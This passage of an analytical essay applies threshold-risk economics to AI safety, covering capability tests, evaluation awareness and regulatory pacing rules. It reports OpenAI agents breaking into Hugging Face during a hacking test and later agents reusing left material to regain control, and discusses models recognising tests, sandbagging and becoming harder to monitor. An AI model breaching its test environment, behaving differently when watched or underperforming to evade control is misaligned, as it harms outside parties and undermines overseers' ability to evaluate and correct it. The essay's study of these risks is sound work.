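The incident resembles the stock-threshold model very closely in one respect, because the earlier activity left behind something that could still cause harm. On July 19, six days after the break-in ended, agents running on a different internal AI model found material that the earlier agents had left and used it to regain control of an internal service. Anyone who had concluded by July 18 that the danger was over would have been wrong.

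In other respects, the incident fits Tankov and De Angelis's noisy alarm better than Liski and Salanié's invisible crossing. OpenAI had signs of trouble in May, June and early July, and according to its report, some of them could have led to an earlier response. The incident responders did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. Better monitoring would have shortened this delay, but no monitoring would help Liski and Salanié's planner.

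The break-in was not a catastrophe in the stock model's sense, because OpenAI and Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords and keys, rebuild damaged systems and shut down the models involved. OpenAI had stopped all use and training of the main research model by July 25. The incident also did not reveal a danger level. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and which OpenAI has since released, but OpenAI had trained the research model to be unusually persistent and to work well with other agents. OpenAI had also switched off some safeguards for the tests, and some of the tasks were impossible to solve honestly. With better isolation, models with the same capability might have done no harm outside the company.

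OpenAI also made the connection quickly, nine days after the break-in began. If that delay were typical, a quiet month would lower a legacy of 20 percent to less than 1 percent. But the victim of this attack noticed it and said so publicly. A break-in that nobody noticed could have stayed hidden for much longer, and a single incident can't show how common such cases are.

### What developers see first

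Outsiders learned that Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold when the company announced it on September 1, before the model's broad release. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to limit the model's most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first.

Three months later, the gap between insiders and outsiders was more serious. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, which said that the companies' researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The public first heard of the discoveries in a government announcement on December 2.

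For those months, the labs knew that the models had the ability, while outsiders could only estimate the chance that they did. Each week without an announcement would have lowered that estimate slightly, even though the ability still existed. The silence was weak evidence of safety because it came partly from a decision about when to speak.

Outsiders still can't check much. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods. They are also withholding the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026). There are good security reasons for this, since the details could help attackers. But without the dates, outsiders can't tell how long the ability has existed, which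 is half of what the legacy formula requires.

The government's warnings also differed. The Rupture Brief reports that three agencies said in a notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency alone signed another calling the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the conflicting warnings unsettled markets for a week.

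This too falls well short of a catastrophic crossing. The companies say that the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public, and have not reported any attack that used them. A model that can find a weakness gives its users knowledge, which does harm only if somebody can exploit it in practice. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so a skilled person could in principle have found them without AI, but AI made it more likely that somebody would. Anthropic and OpenAI point out that American labs are not the only ones doing such research.

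The response is closer to the second theorem than to the first, because the damage depends on how much still relies on the weak cryptography when an attack comes. Newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch to these standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Unlike the planner who retreats and later returns, they will have no reason to go back to the old cryptography if no attack comes.

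If the weaknesses affect encryption, an attacker who has stored intercepted messages could still read them after the switch. The early warning also helps only those who act on it, so a hospital that takes ten years to replace its systems will be exposed for most of that time.

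## Capability tests as imperfect warnings

Diekert's balloon shows no sign of its limit until it bursts, and the planner at 40 in the running example gets no warning either. An AI developer, by contrast, can train a model, test it for dangerous abilities, and only then decide who may use it. If the tests work, this is probably the most hopeful difference between AI and the stock-threshold model.

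A test can also give some idea of how far a model is from a threshold, which surviving a given level never does. Anthropic has an internal test built from engineering problems that its staff have solved, and it estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score 85 percent. Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 percent. If the next model scored 70 percent, that would close about half of the gap. But the 85 percent figure is the company's own estimate, and it marks a policy threshold, which may be far from the level at which models become dangerous.

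The warning also comes after training, which is too late if a model can do harm before its release. Testing can also do harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills.

### Early-warning signals in ecology

Even for natural systems, the assumption of no warning may be too pessimistic. As a lake nears a tipping point, it may recover more slowly from small disturbances. Suppose a lake normally undoes half of any disturbance within a year, but only a tenth when it is close to tipping. If the weather disturbs it just as much in both cases, its typical swings roughly double, and the correlation between one year's reading and the next rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Researchers can look for both changes without knowing where the tipping point is.

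Early warning signs of a tipping point can also mislead. A single severe storm can tip a lake that was far from its tipping point and had not been recovering more slowly from disturbances. Rougher weather also makes a lake's swings larger, which would be a false alarm if the lake were no closer to tipping. With only 25 yearly readings, an estimate of the correlation between one year's reading and the next is typically off by 0.1 to 0.2, so a real rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could easily look like chance.

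Barrett and Dannenberg, who ran the poker-chip experiment, warn that early-warning signals may fail completely or reduce the uncertainty too little to keep people from crossing the threshold. They add that the signals arrive late, when there may be little left to do except adapt or try geoengineering.

Slowing down is a symptom of the whole lake approaching its tipping point, whereas a capability test examines only the AI model. Somebody still has to guess what attackers, defenders and ordinary users will do with the model. But a developer can run the test on every new model without needing decades of readings.

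### What a pass is worth

Two numbers describe how good a test is. The *detection rate* d is the share of dangerous models that set off the alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* f is the share of harmless models that do. If the probability that a model is over the danger level was p before the test, then

risk after a pass = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose p is 10 percent, d is 80 percent and f is 10 percent. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are over the danger level:

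| Result | Over the danger level | Below it | Risk after this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 47% |

A pass therefore lowers the risk from 10 to 2.4 percent. If the detection rate falls to 40 percent, 60 dangerous models pass instead of 20, and a pass lowers the risk only to 6.9 percent, although the developer sees the same result.

Nobody knows the detection rate of a test for catastrophic abilities. Doctors can try a new test on patients already known to have the disease, but AI developers have no collection of models that caused catastrophes.

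The earlier example of the planner at 40 can show how a test changes the best policy. Suppose training and testing a model do no harm, so the society crosses the danger level only if the planner releases the model. The planner gets one attempt and stays at 40 if the alarm sounds. The false-alarm rate is again 10 percent, except for the perfect test.

| Test | Best level to try | Chance of ruin | Expected yearly benefit |
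|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 16.7% | 41.7 |
| Detects 40% | 56.7 | 16.7% | 44.2 |
| Detects 80% | 65.6 | 8.5% | 49.8 |
| Perfect | 70 | 0% | 55 |

The good test lets the planner go further and halves the chance of ruin. The weak test also raises the expected benefit, but the chance of ruin is the same as with no test, because the planner uses all of the extra safety to go further.

A planner who overrates the test does worse. If the test detects 40 percent of dangerous models but the planner believes it detects 80 percent, the planner tries 65.6 and the chance of ruin is 25.6 percent. The average benefit, 43, is still slightly higher than with no test, but anyone who mainly wants to avoid ruin would be better off without the test.

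Tests are also useful for models already in use. In the earlier example of delayed catastrophes, with an average delay of 20 years, a quiet year at 50 lowers the legacy only from 16.7 to 16 percent. Passing the better test would immediately lower it to 4.3 percent.

### Tests with the same blind spot

If one pass leaves a risk of 2.4 percent, a second pass can lower it much further, but only if the tests don't share a flaw that would make both wrong.

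Suppose one in five dangerous models has an ability that the testers don't know how to bring out. Such a model looks harmless on every test and sets off the alarm only 10 percent of the time. Each test catches 97.5 percent of the other dangerous models, so the test's overall detection rate is still 80 percent.

| Tests passed in a row | Risk left if the tests are independent | Risk left if they share the flaw |
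|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 2.2% |

If capability tests share a flaw, a second test catches nearly all the dangerous models that the first missed by chance, but further tests add almost nothing because the remaining models exploit the same flaw in each one. A developer whose model passes ten such tests will greatly underestimate the risk if they multiply the error rates as though the tests were independent.

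AI tests likely share several flaws, since the same staff often write them, use similar prompts, and look for the same dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve companies, and most scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Running more biology tests would not have revealed that Claude Mythos Preview could find new attacks on cryptographic algorithms.

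A different kind of evidence is therefore usually more useful than another test of the same kind. Experts who spend days working with a model may notice things that exam questions can't measure, and outsiders may think of a danger the developer overlooked.

### Getting a model to show what it can do

*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can by giving it good instructions, tools and enough time. When elicitation is weak, a dangerous model can appear safe in a capability test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes eliciting as much scientific help as possible from a model as difficult and error-prone, even for expert researchers who know AI models well.

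One of its tests shows how much the conditions matter. The model receives RNA sequences with scores from an unnamed experiment, and has to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. The company Dyno Therapeutics had already given the task to 57 people from the leading edge of the field, who had two to three hours. Each model got two hours of computing, a million tokens and eight attempts. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model, and slightly better at prediction. Anthropic then gave both models eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, along with more time and twice as many tokens. This time, Opus 5 did slightly worse on every measure but one.

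The difference was much larger in a longer exercise. Anthropic had models plan a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 had two tries. It produced 17 unranked designs in one and none in the other, where it stopped responding for the last eight hours. It kept getting stuck checking its own work.

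Anthropic treats this as evidence that Opus 5 is less capable than its scores suggest, though it more or less concedes that three runs are very few. But getting stuck in self-checking looks more like a behavioral problem than a missing skill, and users might get around it with better instructions or software. If so, the longer exercise underestimates what people will eventually do with the model.

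Conversely, a test can become too easy. On a set of virology questions with images, Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the human expert average of 0.221. Opus 5 scored 0.59, and the three other recent models that Anthropic lists for comparison scored between 0.45 and 0.56. On two longer virology tasks, where the threshold for a notable score is 0.80, Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. Once every new model exceeds the threshold, exceeding it is almost no evidence of which ones are dangerous.

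Anthropic calls its RNA test "necessary but insufficient", meaning that a model needs the ability it measures to design dangerous new sequences, but needs other abilities too. Such a test is most useful while models are failing it. Suppose that every dangerous model scores well. A low score then rules out the danger, but if 60 percent of harmless models also score well, a high score raises a 10 percent risk to only 16 percent. If 95 percent of them do, a high score raises it to only 10.5 percent, and so few models score low that the test can rarely rule out the danger.

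Developers then have to rely on slower and more expensive evidence from people, such as expert testing and trials with human participants. Anthropic collected none for Opus 5 because it did not think the model was more capable than Mythos 5 in this area.

### A trial with 153 novices

A test score is only a proxy for harm, and the largest study of how good a proxy it is was done in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks and up to 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic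 sequence. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use.

The models already outperformed experts on benchmarks of written questions about such work, which suggested they would help a lot. But only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 percent.

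The models were of some use. People who had them did better at growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent), though this could be chance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

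Several things could explain the gap between the benchmark results and the laboratory results. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and a novice can't easily spot such errors. Forty percent of the people with AI never uploaded a picture for it to analyze. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

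The benchmarks look like a false alarm for the models of mid-2025. But the trial is itself a weak test, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. If someone had thought beforehand that such an effect was 50 percent likely, and the trial's false-alarm rate was 5 percent, the lack of a significant difference should lower that estimate only to about 40 percent. The pooled estimate is more informative, since it makes very large effects unlikely.

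The trial was also slow. It ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, by which time Anthropic alone had released two newer generations of its leading model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because models, tools and users' skills are improving. The trial is good evidence that test scores can greatly overstate how much models help beginners, but much weaker evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

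### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a lake, an AI model might behave differently when someone measures it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of the runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a wider trend in which several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

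The 96 percent does not mean the model acted differently in 96 percent of the runs. A model might consider whether it is being tested, decide that it doesn't matter, and carry on. It might also wonder about tests just as often with real users, in which case the thought would not help it distinguish tests from real use.

Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring an effect. Its investigators use tools that partly read a model's internal state, and a judge then scores from 1 to 10 how strongly awareness of being tested shaped the model's behavior. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness could be linked to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached that score, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or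 no estimate of the direction or size of the resulting change in behavior. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the rest of the audit.

This matters most when testers want to know what a model *will* do, such as whether it will try to escape its test environment. Suppose a test detects 80 percent of models with a dangerous tendency if they don't suspect they're being tested, and none if they do. If half of the dangerous models suspect the test, its detection rate is 40 percent, and a model that passes has a 6.9 percent chance of being dangerous instead of 2.4 percent. Repeating the test won't help much, because a model that recognized it the first time will probably recognize it again.

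Tests of what a model *can* do become less accurate only if the model performs below its ability. AI models can deliberately underperform when prompted to, but as of December 2025 AISI had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes, and that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. It lists both among the limitations of its assessment of misaligned models.

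### How companies decide when they are unsure

Real tests often give unclear results, and the developer has to decide whether to treat them as a pass or an alarm. In May 2025, Anthropic was testing how much Claude Opus 4 could help people make biological weapons. According to its *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out the level of help that called for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards.

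A small example shows what this rule does. Suppose that 50 percent of dangerous models set off a clear alarm, 40 percent give an unclear result, and 10 percent clearly pass. For harmless models, the figures are 5, 25 and 70 percent. With the same 10 percent prior as before:

| Unclear results count as | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models restricted | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass | 50% | 5% | 5.5% |
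| An alarm | 90% | 30% | 1.6% |

If a developer counts unclear results as alarms, a pass becomes much stronger evidence that a model is harmless, even though the test itself is no better. But the developer also ends up putting safeguards on six times as many harmless models.

Anthropic still follows this rule for known weapons. Although it finds it hard to be fully confident that any model has reached its threshold for these weapons, it "conservatively" treats its recent models as if they had. Anthropic adds in the Opus 5 system card that exactly when a model crosses the threshold matters less once the necessary safeguards are in place.

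Anthropic uses its judgment differently for novel weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, it decided "with some uncertainty" that the model was below the threshold. It came to the same conclusion about Opus 5.5 later in September. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Mythos 5.1 on the tests, so Anthropic based its decision largely on the findings of experts who had tried to use the model. They found that it struggled to come up with original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on abstracts, and made errors that a non-expert would miss.

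Although Opus 5.5 was below the threshold, Anthropic gave it wider biology safeguards, which also restrict research that could be used for good or harm. It gave the weaker Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, also below the threshold, only the narrower safeguards. In practice, the safeguards become stricter before a model reaches the threshold, which makes the exact test result less important.

In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was below the threshold too. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes mixed results from Anthropic's expert exercise. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Yet no report so far has scored above 3 out of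 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing research and analyzing data but poor at judging what was new or important.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but not with how Anthropic reached it. He wants to know what number would have put the model over the threshold. Without such a number, each model looks like a modest improvement on the last, and the company can always decide the threshold is still some way off. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses these models share, and doubts that the present method would catch this in advance.

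He has a good point, and the experts' findings strengthen it. The case for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 rests on weaknesses in judgment, and a better method could quickly remove such a weakness. Even without a new model, users might find a way around it after release, when the tests are over.

Stelling and colleagues recommend leaving a safety margin because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. Whether a margin works depends on how far each new model advances. Suppose the danger level is 50 and an alarm sounds from 45 upwards. If each new model is 4 points above the last, at least one must land between 45 and 50 and set off the alarm while it is still safe. If each is 10 points above the last, the chance of this is one in two, and at 20 points it is one in four. When a step skips the margin, the first model to set off the alarm is already over the danger level. The test can still prevent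 that model's release, but not whatever it does inside the company.

### When an imperfect warning is worth having

Despite these flaws, a capability test can be a useful warning, even if it is often wrong, if it leads somebody to make a better decision than they would have made without it.

Suppose that releasing a model without restrictions is worth 10 to society, but costs 100 if the model turns out to be over the danger level. The developer can take precautions, such as vetting every user, that remove the danger completely and cost a fixed amount. The risk before testing is 10 percent again. Precautions are worth taking whenever the risk multiplied by 100 is more than they cost:

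| Cost of precautions | Worth taking if the risk is above | Value of a test that detects 80% | Value of a test that detects 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5% | 2.2 | 0 |
| 9 | 9% | 5.5 | 1.8 |

When precautions cost 2, even the better test has no value, because the risk after a pass is 2.4 percent and the developer should take the precautions whatever the result. Anthropic describes this situation for known weapons, where it applies the safeguards anyway. When precautions cost 5, the better test is useful because a pass makes it reasonable to release the model without them, but the weaker test is not, because the risk after a pass is 6.9 percent, which is still too high. When precautions cost 9, both tests help.

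Testing is therefore most useful when caution is expensive. A developer that can cheaply restrict a model may do better to spend its effort on good restrictions than on finding out precisely whether the model needs them. (Real precautions don't remove the danger completely. Anthropic describes the remaining risk from known weapons as low but not negligible.)

The warning also has to leave society enough time to prepare. If progress speeds up, a warning that used to be early enough can come too late, even if the test and the danger level stay the same. In the running example, racing adds 4 points a year, so an alarm at 45 comes 15 months before a danger level of 50. If society needs two years to prepare, for instance to replace vulnerable software in hospitals, the alarm has to sound at 42. If AI then doubles the speed of progress, the alarm has to sound at 34, which the society in the example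 has already passed.

People also have to act on the warning. In the first example, 90 of the 170 alarms were false, and staff who investigate repeated false alarms may start to dismiss them. Two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert. It helps if a company says beforehand what it will do after each result, but Stelling and colleagues found the companies' commitments so vague that outsiders can hardly predict what the companies will do.

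Even a developer that responds perfectly to a warning controls only its own models. Rivals that haven't run the test, or don't believe the result, may go ahead anyway. Narrowing the range of possible danger levels from 100 units to 20 would be a major scientific achievement, but with the stakes in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, it would not have kept any group from catastrophe.

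## Rules for pacing AI when the simple model fails

In the simple model, a speed limit serves no purpose because the planner gains nothing by going slowly. Yet most proposals now under debate would slow AI down rather than stop it at a chosen level. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

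In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström argues that slowing to 50 km/h is not enough and that the driver has to stop. This is correct in the simple model, because a driver who sees nothing and keeps going will reach the edge at any speed. Slowing down helps only if the fog may lift, if someone is building a barrier in the meantime, or if the driver can see far enough ahead to brake, and every good argument for pacing AI depends on at least one of these conditions.

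### A speed limit that follows the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study the case where uncertainty about a technology may shrink. Society can learn *by doing*, which means scaling the technology up and seeing what happens. It can also learn *by waiting*, because researchers may understand today's systems better next year. Waiting delays the benefits, but learning by doing is risky because, in the model, nobody can scale the technology back down.

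Diekert's planner learns nothing by waiting. Suppose the planner at 40 in the running example knows that researchers will find out within a year whether the danger level is below 50. Moving to 50 at once yields an average of 41.7 a year. Waiting yields 40 in the first year. After that, the planner moves to 50 if the danger level is not below 50, which has a five-in-six chance, and otherwise stays at 40. This yields an average of 48.3 a year. On average, waiting therefore yields 1.7 less in the first year and 6.7 more in every later year.

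In practice a company decides how fast to develop AI, and a regulator can only set the rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it bears only part of the harm or gets an outsized share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how much more willing it is to take risks, but it can tax, subsidize or forbid any path of development.

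They propose an *adaptive speed limit*, the highest level permitted on each date, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The company pays nothing below the limit and may never exceed it. The regulator sets the limit by working out how fast it would go if it ran the company itself with only the information it has.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case than this limit. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case no rule can beat the path the regulator would have chosen. The harder part of the proof shows that a better-informed company never makes things worse. Under the limit, it can depart from the regulator's path only by going slower. Since it is more willing to take risks than society is, any news bad enough to slow it down would also have slowed society down.

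The running example shows how this works. Suppose the limit is 50 and the regulator puts the risk of moving there at one in six. Society gains from the move if the risk is below 20 percent. A company that would keep a benefit of 20 after a catastrophe gains from it if the risk is below 33 percent. The company runs private tests, which give the higher of two possible figures one time in three:

| What the company's tests show | What the company does | Average benefit to society |
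|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | Moves to 50 | 41.7 |
| A risk of 10% or 30% | Moves to 50 in both cases | 41.7 |
| A risk of 5% or 40% | Moves only if the risk is 5% | 45 |

With tests that show 10 or 30 percent, society would have preferred the company not to advance at 30. But the average never falls below 41.7, the result the regulator would have achieved by deciding alone. A tax could do better if the regulator knew exactly how much the company wanted to advance. If the company wanted to advance more than the regulator thought, it would pay the tax and go too far.

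Some other rules have an equally good worst case, such as the same limit combined with a subsidy for getting close to it. Koh and Sanguanmoo exclude these by requiring that the regulator still want to follow the rule later, which economists call *time consistency*. Once the company is under way, the regulator does better to cancel the subsidy, because a company with bad news is then more likely to stop early. The company can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe the regulator's promise of a subsidy. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the plain speed limit is the only rule that has the best worst case and that the regulator never wants to change. The second property is useful for AI because one government can rarely bind the next.

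The theorem drops two of the simple model's assumptions: that one planner controls the stock and that nothing is learned before a crossing. To apply it, the regulator has to measure the level of the technology at every date, which is hard when the available measures of AI capability give different results. The model also covers only one company, and it leaves out rivals abroad that ignore the limit and companies more cautious than society.

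One objection is that a speed limit may sacrifice large benefits while people learn little from it. Koh and Sanguanmoo partly agree. With hindsight, they consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments" premature, because people have since learned a lot from scaling without significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They reply that the limit should rise when the evidence is reassuring. They also show that their result still holds if waiting gives people time to make a harmful technology safe, as long as making it safe is no easier at larger scales. They leave open where the limits should be and who should set them.

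### Starting slowly and speeding up

The simple planner makes one large move and then stops. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) give almost the opposite advice, that society should adopt a new technology slowly at first and then speed up. In their model, a technology spreads through the economy sector by sector. As with Liski and Salanié's legacy, a period without a disaster makes one less likely but doesn't rule it out. If a disaster comes, some sectors that use the technology will be unable to go back to the old one.

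A sector should therefore switch to the new technology when

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

where μ is the current probability that the technology will lead to a disaster, λ is the rate at which the disaster arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss includes both the harm and the value of the old technology that the sector has given up. Each quiet year lowers μ, so more sectors pass the test.

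For example, suppose μ starts at 20 percent, a disaster would take ten years on average to arrive, and a sector has an even chance of being stuck. The harm would be between 1 and 10 times a sector's output, spread evenly across sectors. The new technology starts out 25 percent more productive than the old one, which improves by 1 percent a year, and society discounts the future at 5 percent a year. The best share of sectors to switch is then:

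| Years without a disaster | If the new technology improves by 3% a year | If it improves by 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 5 | 5% | 3% |
| 10 | 15% | 9% |
| 20 | 60% | 37% |

When the technology improves faster, society should usually adopt it *more slowly*. This surprising result appears in the last column, and Acemoglu and Lensman prove it more generally. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and its benefits grow so quickly that most of them lie in the future, where a short delay now hardly affects them. This is also their best reply to the objection that caution sacrifices too many benefits, though it depends on the assumption that harm grows in proportion to capability.

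To apply the rule, a regulator needs to know which sectors use the technology and how much harm each could do. It could then set a different tax for each sector. If it can't set separate taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. Neither policy covers a model that a lab uses only for its own research.

In the model, society also learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover harms mainly through use, they learn less when adoption starts slowly. Joshua Gans has shown that learning through use can justify faster adoption, provided that people can reverse it.

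### Testing on a few people first

A middle course is to let a few people use the system first. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system to everyone or must try it on a limited group. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether the developer may release it widely or must withdraw it.

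Economists would usually recommend a *Pigouvian tax*, which charges a developer for the harm its product does to others. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this fails when developers are more optimistic than the regulator and keep their beliefs private. Suppose that releasing a system is worth 10 to its developer, and the regulator expects it to cause 12 in harm. A developer who must pay for all the harm but expects only 4 will release it. Tripling the charge would correct for this developer's optimism, but a developer who expects 8 would then expect to pay 24, twice the harm the regulator expects, and might hold back a system that was worth releasing. The regulator can't tell the two developers apart. The two-stage rule avoids this problem because the regulator needs to see only the results of the trial.

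Many regulators already work this way. In 2015, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "sandboxes", in which firms try new financial products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since copied the idea. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a trial that a developer ran voluntarily.

How much a trial reveals depends on its size. In the model, the chance that a trial with m users produces useful information is

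(m/κ)^α

where κ is the number of users that makes it certain and α is below 1. If κ is a million and α is 0.5, a trial with 10,000 users has only a 10 percent chance of revealing anything. If α is 0.1, the chance is 63 percent.

This approach assumes a small-scale warning instead of no warning, and it suits harms such as fraud or political manipulation. It also assumes that harm is proportional to the number of users, so a trial on 1 percent of the population does 1 percent of the harm, and withdrawing the AI ends that harm. But a catastrophe that a single user can cause doesn't shrink with the number of users. If any of 10,000 testers could start it, and a handful of them are the only people likely to try, the trial carries much more than a hundredth of the risk of a full release to a million people. The developer can vet the testers, but vetted testers are less likely to reveal what malicious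 users would do.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* is about building the barrier rather than waiting for the fog to lift. A lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up a second stock, safety knowledge S, which reduces the danger from every later model. The chance of catastrophe per month is

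λ = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt) × e^(−S)

F is capability, measured from 0 to 1 as in Gan's model of racing labs, h is the state risk from having a model of that capability, and k is the transition risk from each advance. Both risks halve with each increase of about 0.69 in S.

A regulator wants to make two promises. The first, a *ceiling*, is that the combined monthly hazard from all the companies will never exceed 0.0492, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The second, a *deadline*, is that no capability level will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, since a rival country might otherwise take the lead. Full speed again takes 18 months, so the lab has at most 30 months.

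To see whether the regulator can keep both promises, Gan works backwards from the last model. Without any safety knowledge, having that model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge has to halve the hazard 5.84 times to bring it under the ceiling. Each halving takes 2.94 months even if the lab puts every chip into safety research, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months under any schedule. During those months, it would have no chips left for advancing capability.

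The minimum depends on how productive safety research is. At half the productivity the scenario assumes, the lab would need 34.4 months, which is more than it has. Below 57 percent of the assumed productivity, no rule can satisfy both promises.

Gan then looks for a rule that does keep them. In Gan's rule, the lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, while its stock of chips quadruples. It then follows the original full-speed path, a year late. Following that path on time would have taken half of its chips, but now it takes an eighth, so the lab can put the rest into safety research until it finishes in month 30. The rule works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results don't show whether any rule works.

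At 69 percent, this policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, against 75 percent at full speed. (The 75 percent assumes the full productivity, so on equal terms the difference would be even larger.) The cost falls on customers, who get no service at all for 30 months. They lose everything they would have received over two years and 13 percent of the value over five. Milder versions cost less but leave less room for error:

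| Policy | Productivity it needs | Chance of catastrophe at the assumed productivity | Service value lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare chips on safety | 69% of assumed | 2% | 13% |
| 12 months of safety research, then the usual 5% on safety | 108% | 9% | 4.7% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% on safety | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

These figures are judgments about a scenario, not estimates. As in Gan's model of racing labs, the main inputs come from the AI Futures Project. The productivity of safety research rests on the project's guess that a good regulatory regime would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan chose the productivity that produces this result if the regime amounts to a 12-month pause. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Different inputs would change the 17.2 months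 and the 8 percent, but the logic of the minimum would still hold.

The ceiling also gives less protection than it seems to. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would mean a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance is much lower here only because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period.

Gan's model still has a single controller but drops the sharp, fixed danger level. It also requires somebody to observe the hazard, which is far harder than counting chips. If safety research is less productive than assumed, a ceiling on the hazard protects people by forcing a longer delay, which is 25 months at half the assumed productivity and 52 months at a quarter. If a rule instead fixes how a lab uses its chips, the delay is known in advance, but the risk depends on how productive the research turns out to be.

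### Four ways to slow a lab

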